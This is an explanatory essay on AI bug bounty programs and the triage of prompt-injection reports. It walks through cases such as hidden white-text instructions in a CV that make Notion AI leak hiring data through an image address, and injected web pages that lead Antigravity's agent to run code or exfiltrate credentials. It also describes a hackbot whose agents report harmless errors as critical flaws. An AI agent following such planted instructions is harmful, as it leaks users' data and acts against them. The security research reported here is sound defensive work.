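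OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, explicitly includes prompt injection. It covers attacker text that takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but it also excludes less reliable attacks that would still be dangerous if an attacker emailed them to a million people.

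Anthropic's HackerOne rules cover flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and don't mention prompt injection by name. They also make users responsible for some risks. For example, when a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, turns on automatic acceptance of edits, the agent can change any file in its working folder, and other software may then run those files. Thacker's guide places less responsibility on users than Anthropic does.

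HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* recommends that companies writing their own rules state which AI flaws are in and out of scope. In its sample severity table, HackerOne rates prompt injection by its consequences, with "High-Impact Prompt Injection" at the top. HackerOne suggests excluding harmless hallucinations.

### When different bugs share a name

A report of a bug with serious impact can still go unpaid if it looks like an earlier report. Thacker complains that some program managers and developers treat reports as duplicates because each contains the words "prompt injection", even though the bugs need different fixes. He says this has cost him and his friends money. He advises hackers to name the actual flaw in the title, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

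The bounty platforms' guidance mostly supports him. Barlow (2025), in *Preventing the growing costs of repeat and duplicate bug bounty submissions*, quotes Inti De Ceukelaire of the platform Intigriti, who tests for duplicates by asking whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* gives the example of ten SQL injection flaws in different queries and resources, which are not one bug just because they belong to the same class. Under HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards*, a later report that needs a substantially different fix should earn a full bounty, while one that the planned fix already covers may earn little or nothing. Thacker's email assistant has three bugs by any of these tests.

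Two other HackerOne standards help hackers who report injection. Programs should judge a chain of flaws by its overall impact, even if one flaw is already known or out of scope, so they should not reject a report about stolen data just because they already knew about the injection. Programs should also pay again when a hacker gets around an earlier fix. If a company responds to a report by adding a line to its system prompt, it may soon owe another bounty to someone who rewords the attack. Blocking the harmful action would be cheaper in the long run. But programs can opt out of these standards.

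Hackers also can't see what fix a company is planning. In May 2026 Anthropic was working on a broad repair for flaws that let attackers make Claude Code run commands without asking for permission. It still accepted reports of such flaws, but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the planned repair would fix them. This is fair if the repair covers them all, but hackers have to trust the company that it does.

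HackerOne has added to the confusion about terms. Expert Insights' *HackerOne*, summarising the company's 2025 report, describes a 540 percent rise in "prompt-injection vulnerabilities" and calls them an "attack vector" in the same sentence.

### The Notion AI report

Triage can also stop a valid report before the company sees it. On 24 December 2025 the security firm PromptArmor used HackerOne to report a flaw in Notion AI, the assistant in Notion's document software. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a job applicant's CV with instructions hidden in tiny white text. A user uploads the CV and asks the assistant to update a hiring tracker. The assistant then adds an image to the tracker, with the document's text in the image address.

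Notion asked whether the user trusted the outside site only after it had saved the edit and the user's browser had requested the image, so the attacker received salary expectations and notes on candidates whatever the user answered.

HackerOne's triage team asked for the report in a different format, which PromptArmor supplied the same day. PromptArmor learned on 29 December that the report had been closed as "Not applicable", and published its findings on 7 January 2026. Notion contacted PromptArmor that day, explained that HackerOne had handled the report before Notion's team saw it, and had a fix running by that night.

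PromptArmor does not give the triage team's reason, so the case doesn't show that the words "prompt injection" were to blame. The case does fit Thacker's account of root causes, because Notion could fix the unsafe edits within hours, without waiting for a model that never follows hidden instructions. It also shows that asking for approval works as a fix only if the software waits for the answer.

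HackerOne has since automated much of this work. Lee (2026), HackerOne's vice president of operations, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that AI agents now process nearly half of all reports and close clear-cut duplicates, spam, informative and not-applicable reports. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler cases. But a valid flaw can look like a clear-cut rejection, as in the Notion report. If a hacker comments on an automatically closed report, it goes back to a person, so explaining why a bug needs its own fix may still get the report accepted.

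### Known issues in Antigravity

A company can also rule out reports by announcing that it already knows about the problem. In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, based on Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported flaws in Windsurf that May, and several were still in Google's version, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*.

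By default, the agent decided whether a command was safe to run. Rehberger used injected instructions to make it download and run a program. He also got it to leak secrets from a developer's files, once through a web request and once through an image. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a web page disguised as a programming guide makes the agent steal credentials and code through its browser. The browser could visit only sites on an approved list, but Willison points out that the default list included one where anyone can record incoming requests.

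After researchers began sending reports, Google published a list of known issues. According to Willison, the list included data exfiltration and code execution through prompt injection, which made reports of them ineligible for rewards. Google (2023) had already excluded known issues in its first criteria for AI reports. deadbits' *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes a similar reply from Google, which said that an Antigravity report was out of scope and covered expected behaviour or a known issue.

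"Data exfiltration through prompt injection" describes an outcome that many different bugs can produce. Rehberger's image leak and web-request leak need separate fixes, as do the first and third bugs in Thacker's email assistant. A company can reasonably decline to pay for information it already has, but a hacker who found another route could tell Google something new and still not be paid.

The exclusion had limits. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes Google asking for a report if the agent runs commands after the user has turned off automatic execution. The security firm Pillar Security found a comparable flaw, in which prompt injection could run an attacker's code even in Antigravity's Secure Mode. According to CyberScoop, Pillar reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. The attack began with injected text,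 but Pillar could point to a specific protection that had failed.

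## 2026: flaws in AI products and bug hunting with AI agents

### The Bondu toy

In January 2026 a neighbour asked Thacker whether two AI toys she had ordered for her children were safe. The toys came from Bondu, whose stuffed animals use an LLM to talk with children. Thacker asked Margolis, Gardner's first co-host on Critical Thinking, to help him look at the servers behind the toy's mobile app.

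About half an hour into his search, Margolis noticed a Bondu address in a content security policy. It led to the company's admin panel, which had a Google login button and accepted both his ordinary Google account and Thacker's.

According to Thacker's *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (2026), the panel held the transcript of every conversation, along with children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, and the goals their parents had set for them. It could also restart the toys and update their software. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports about 50,000 exposed chats. The two hackers also found an access-control flaw that let anyone who guessed a child's ID retrieve the child's profile.

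Neither flaw required prompt injection, because neither involved the model. Google's login established who a visitor was, but Bondu never checked whether that person was allowed to use the panel. The standard fixes are to admit only approved staff accounts and to check permissions on every profile request. AI did make the flaws more serious, because Bondu's servers gave the model each child's profile and earlier conversations as context, so the company had a reason to keep the records it exposed.

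Margolis emailed Bondu's support team on a Saturday afternoon and contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later. Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes after receiving the full report and fixed both flaws by the next day. Its engineers found a few similar problems, and its logs showed access only by the researchers. Bondu also began setting up a bug bounty program. Thacker was pleased with the response but still stopped liking smart toys, partly because everyone at Bondu shared the customer support work and so had access to the chats.

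The post's timeline dates these events to January 2025, almost certainly a typo for 2026. The toy used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Thacker also says that Margolis had to reach the chief executive over a weekend, and 10 January was a Saturday in 2026 but a Friday in 2025. The OECD's incident record, *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), has the same date as Thacker's post, 29 January 2026.

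### A hackbot built by two people

By then Thacker was also using AI to do the hacking. He and xssdoctor, a full-time cardiologist who goes by JD, had each spent a year writing "skills" for Claude Code, instructions that prepare the agent for a particular kind of task. Thacker's skills were for searching widely for neglected systems, while JD's were for examining one application's code closely. In *The Bug Bounty Singularity*, published on 1 July 2026, Thacker and JD describe how they combined the two approaches in a hackbot that runs in the cloud and works through a list of bounty targets.

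The two men had a first version of the bot running within three hours. Eight hours later it had used a quarter of their tokens and filled a dashboard with mostly worthless reports. The same skills had found real bugs when the men ran them on their own computers, but there they had been steering the agent more than they realised. When they began logging everything the bot did, they saw that it gave up on each target after about 20 minutes.

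They first tried running the worker agents in a loop, with each result generating new tasks. The workers kept going for hours, even on sites with almost nothing to attack. So they added an orchestrator, an agent that watches a worker and moves it on if the target looks poor. If the target looks promising, the orchestrator tells the worker to continue, sometimes by insisting there is definitely a bug to find.

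About 80 percent of the findings were still false positives. For example, a worker could report a harmless error message as a critical flaw. Thacker suggested adding a validator, an agent whose only job is to disprove the workers' findings. The validator reduced the false positive rate to about 60 percent.

The findings improved most from keeping the bot logged in to the sites it tested, a task that had at one point used 80 percent of its tokens. Many access-control flaws can be found only with an account, because the tester has to check whether one user can reach another user's data. PentesterLab (2026) concludes from the post that most of the work in building a useful hackbot lies outside the model.

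### What the 89 percent counts

Thacker and JD count 126 reports from the first half of 2026, sent to HackerOne programs, to Google and directly to companies, with 88 rated high or critical. Most describe ordinary web flaws, such as missing login checks or permissions that let users change other people's records. In a portal for Google's business partners, for instance, Claude Code found that one partner's administrator could give another account Google's own top administrator role because the server didn't check who was allowed to grant it.

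The pair describe 112 of the 126 reports they submitted, or 89 percent, as confirmed real. This is compatible with the bot's 60 percent false positive rate, which applies to its findings after validation but before submission. If that rate held throughout, 112 real bugs would have come with about 168 false ones, and somebody would have had to discard roughly 150 of those before submission. HackerOne's *Welcome, Hackbots* requires human experts to confirm every finding before it goes to a program, so the two hackers presumably did this. They say little about it in their post, and even describe a system that they point at a target and walk away from.

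The 89 percent is also generous because it includes reports still under review, as well as 35 duplicates. A duplicate usually describes a real bug, but the earlier report may have been rejected.

The record of XBOW, a startup with an autonomous AI penetration tester, offers a useful comparison. XBOW's agent reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard in 2025, and Waisman (2025), in *XBOW on HackerOne*, reports that it then came first worldwide for the second quarter. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcomes of most of its nearly 1,060 reports, which the table groups in the same way as the hackbot's:

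| Outcome | Thacker and JD's hackbot | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or awaiting a decision | 77 (61%) | 591 (57%) |
| Duplicate | 35 (28%) | 208 (20%) |
| Informative or not applicable | 14 (11%) | 245 (23%) |

About 77 percent of XBOW's reports were real by Thacker and JD's definition. XBOW's own figures contradict its claim that program owners confirmed every submission. The hackbot had a better rate, but it ran on newer models and its owners had far fewer reports to check, so it isn't necessarily the better bot. XBOW's staff also reviewed findings before submitting them.

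XBOW relies less on a model's opinion to validate findings. If its agent claims that a page will run an attacker's script, a separate browser opens the page and checks whether the script ran. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt explains why in NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, warning against trusting language models that report a vulnerability. This kind of check is harder to build for the access-control flaws that fill Thacker and JD's list, because software can confirm that one user saw another's record, but somebody has to know whether the company intended that.

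### What the bugs earned

The hackbot's largest bounty was $15,000, for a flaw that let an attacker take over an account after one click. The list of bugs gives amounts for eleven other bounties, which total $38,326. Many reports were still unpaid. Thacker and JD say a skilled hacker can now spend hundreds of dollars on tokens to earn thousands in bounties, but they don't publish their total costs.

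Two of the bounties were for flaws in AI features. A supply chain software company paid $500 for markdown image exfiltration, the technique used against Bard in 2023. Google paid $7,500 for a flaw in its Gmail MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. An agent with permission only to read and draft mail could use one of the server's tools to move messages to the bin or mark them as spam. Gmail's ordinary programming interface refused the same request because of a permission check that the MCP server did not apply.

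The rewards for these two reports are not enough to show that companies now pay much more for permission flaws than for data exfiltration through a model. The reports went to different companies and had different severity ratings, and a third of the Gmail reward was a bonus connected with Google's bugSWAT event. Google had paid Carta's team $20,000 for the attack on Bard. It paid only $500, which the hackers split, for another of the hackbot's finds, a permission flaw that exposed the contact details of thousands of partners.

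### How Thacker's forecasts have fared

Thacker used to be more optimistic about the future of bug bounties. His index of posts, *Content about hacking and bug bounty*, lists one from January 2021 called "Bug bounty isn't dying. It's the future." By 9 June 2025 he was writing about how bug bounties might end.

In *This is How They Tell Me Bug Bounty Ends*, Thacker estimated that hackbots of the time could find perhaps 1 percent of the flaws in a well-defended application. He still predicted that by the end of 2025 a hackbot working with a skilled human would earn more than it cost to run. He also thought the first team to do this well would report more than 500 real bugs that year.

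The first prediction was about right. Thacker and JD date the change to December 2025, although they also credit Claude 4.6, and Lee says the surge of AI reports on HackerOne began in February 2026. Without published costs, it's hard to say more precisely when hackbots became profitable.

XBOW came close to 500 bugs, with 433 reports resolved or triaged, and passed 500 if duplicates count. BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’* reports that autonomous agents together filed more than 560 valid reports on HackerOne in the year to June 2025, the period covered by its 2025 study. So the forecast was already close to coming true when Thacker made it. But XBOW was a company building a product, and it hasn't shown that the bounties covered its costs. Two hackers working in their own time had found only 112 bugs by mid-2026, by their own generous count.

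In February 2026, Thacker predicted in *AI's Impact on Software and Bug Bounty* that hunters would submit twice as many bugs across the platforms in 2026 as in 2025. He expected that companies would then run hackbots on their own software, leaving fewer bugs for outsiders to report over the following year or two.

Submissions do seem to have about doubled. HackerOne received 130 percent more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Lee, and October was almost as busy as September, the record month. Other programs have grown even faster. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports a rise of 453 percent since October 2025.

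Valid reports have not grown as fast as submissions, at least in the figures so far. HackerOne counted 9 percent more valid reports in the year to June 2026 than the 84,900 in its *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*. The later count covered only five months of the surge, and some reports were probably still waiting for a verdict. In a press release for a validation product, HackerOne said that the share of findings it confirmed as exploitable had stayed at about 25 percent while submissions grew 76 percent. If so, valid reports should rise much faster in the next annual count.

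Sprague told Zorz that payouts to researchers rose 26 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and grew even faster in the third quarter. In February, *The Future of Bug Bounty* (2026), a rough draft on Thacker's site, had warned that hackbots would take most of the bugs within a few months. Because the payout figures are totals, a small group with good hackbots could still be earning more while everyone else earns less.

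It is too early to tell whether the predicted decline will happen. In August 2025, XBOW decided to stop competing for leaderboard rank and concentrate on testing customers' software before release, which fits Thacker's reasoning. But Lee expects HackerOne's volume to keep climbing.

Some programs have already pulled back for a different reason, which is that they can't cope with the reports they get:

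- The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bounty on 31 January to reduce what *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls "terror reporting".
- HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in open-source software, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) in April.
- GitHub split its program into a public and a private one in July after a flood of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026) describes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.
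- Google froze its open-source bounty program, which Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, connects in October with poorly researched AI reports.

Valid reports are part of the problem too. The number of valid but unfixed reports on HackerOne grew 131 percent between 2024 and 2026, even though companies were fixing flaws faster. Privacy Guides notes that a senior Linux maintainer had seen AI reports improve sharply, and asks whether HackerOne was worried about junk or about more good reports than anyone could afford to pay for and fix. At the software company Elastic, however, analysts spend most of their time on reports that they eventually close as informative or not applicable.

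### The case for human judgment

Sprague argues that people are still better than AI at judging what a flaw means for a particular business. A hacker may notice that customers can abuse a refund process or skip an approval, even though every page works as its programmer intended. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 72 percent of researchers named such business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. Sprague expects routine bugs to pay less and won't say how long the human advantage will last.

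In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026) adds that hunters who all use the same models will share the same blind spots. The high number of duplicate reports fits this, since similar bots tend to find the same bugs. Shared blind spots are a good reason to keep a variety of testers, though different tools and instructions can also provide some of that variety. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells access to human hackers.

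In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, co-founder Michiel Prins says hackbots do well on flaws with predictable behaviour and clear results, while individual researchers find most of the serious, business-critical ones. That division has already shifted. Thacker and JD's bot has since found dozens of serious access-control flaws, which often depend on what each kind of user is supposed to do. In his February draft, Thacker dismisses the idea that AI can't handle complex chains or business logic, though he still expects the strangest bugs to survive longest.

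A less serious project shows how a hacker and a model can divide the work. In August 2026, Thacker (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue to look for a bug in the game NetHack that would let him duplicate items and reach the top of a leaderboard. Within a few hours, the model found a way to crash the game by changing the size of its window. Another hacker, turb0, had suspected a problem there a year earlier. Thacker admits he is not nearly as good as turb0 at finding deep flaws in source code. The model made up for this, but Thacker chose the target and knew what kind of crash would be useful.

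### Operation Floodlight

If hackbots reduce the work of finding bugs, systems that no bounty program covers become easier targets. On the day he published the hackbot post, Thacker also proposed Operation Floodlight, under which the US government would pay outsiders who find serious flaws in critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water systems. He adapted the idea from Operation Patchlight, Miles Brundage's proposal to use AI to help defenders find and fix vulnerable code.

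A hacker would report a flaw to a central office, probably run by or with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its staff would confirm the flaw, find the system's owner, help with the repair and pay the hacker from public funds. Thacker suggests separate bounties for finding the owner because he expects that to be difficult.

He proposes paying $1,000 to $2,000 for a high-severity flaw and $2,000 to $5,000 for a critical one, and says more would be better. These sums are modest, since hunters can already get $5,000 or more from a company for a critical bug. But even at $5,000 each, the smallest pilot he mentions, $25 million, would pay for 5,000 critical reports if it had no other costs.

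The main legal difficulty is that Floodlight would cover private companies that have not invited anyone to test their systems, as owners do in a normal bounty program. Thacker wants a safe harbor, a guarantee that hackers who follow the rules will not face legal action. A promise from federal prosecutors would not be enough, because US computer crime law also lets owners sue over unauthorised access. Congress would probably have to change the law, or the owners would have to agree to the testing. Thacker cites a Defense Department program that passes vulnerability reports to defence contractors, but those contractors take part voluntarily.

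His proposed rules forbid destructive tests, taking more data than the evidence requires, and any test that could affect patient care or public safety. Hackers would have to stop as soon as further proof could cause harm. These rules would require more restraint than some of the hackbot's own work showed. At a company that monitors home alarms, two flaws that Thacker and JD reported were proved by changing live records and then restoring them. Even a brief change like that could be dangerous on an emergency service's system, so a bot would need firm technical limits on what it could alter.

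Thacker treats money for repairs as optional. HackerOne's growing backlog suggests this funding should be central, since even companies that chose to run bounty programs are struggling to fix what hackers find. A small water utility with old software and no security staff would struggle much more, and a verified report would do little to help it without someone to make the repair.
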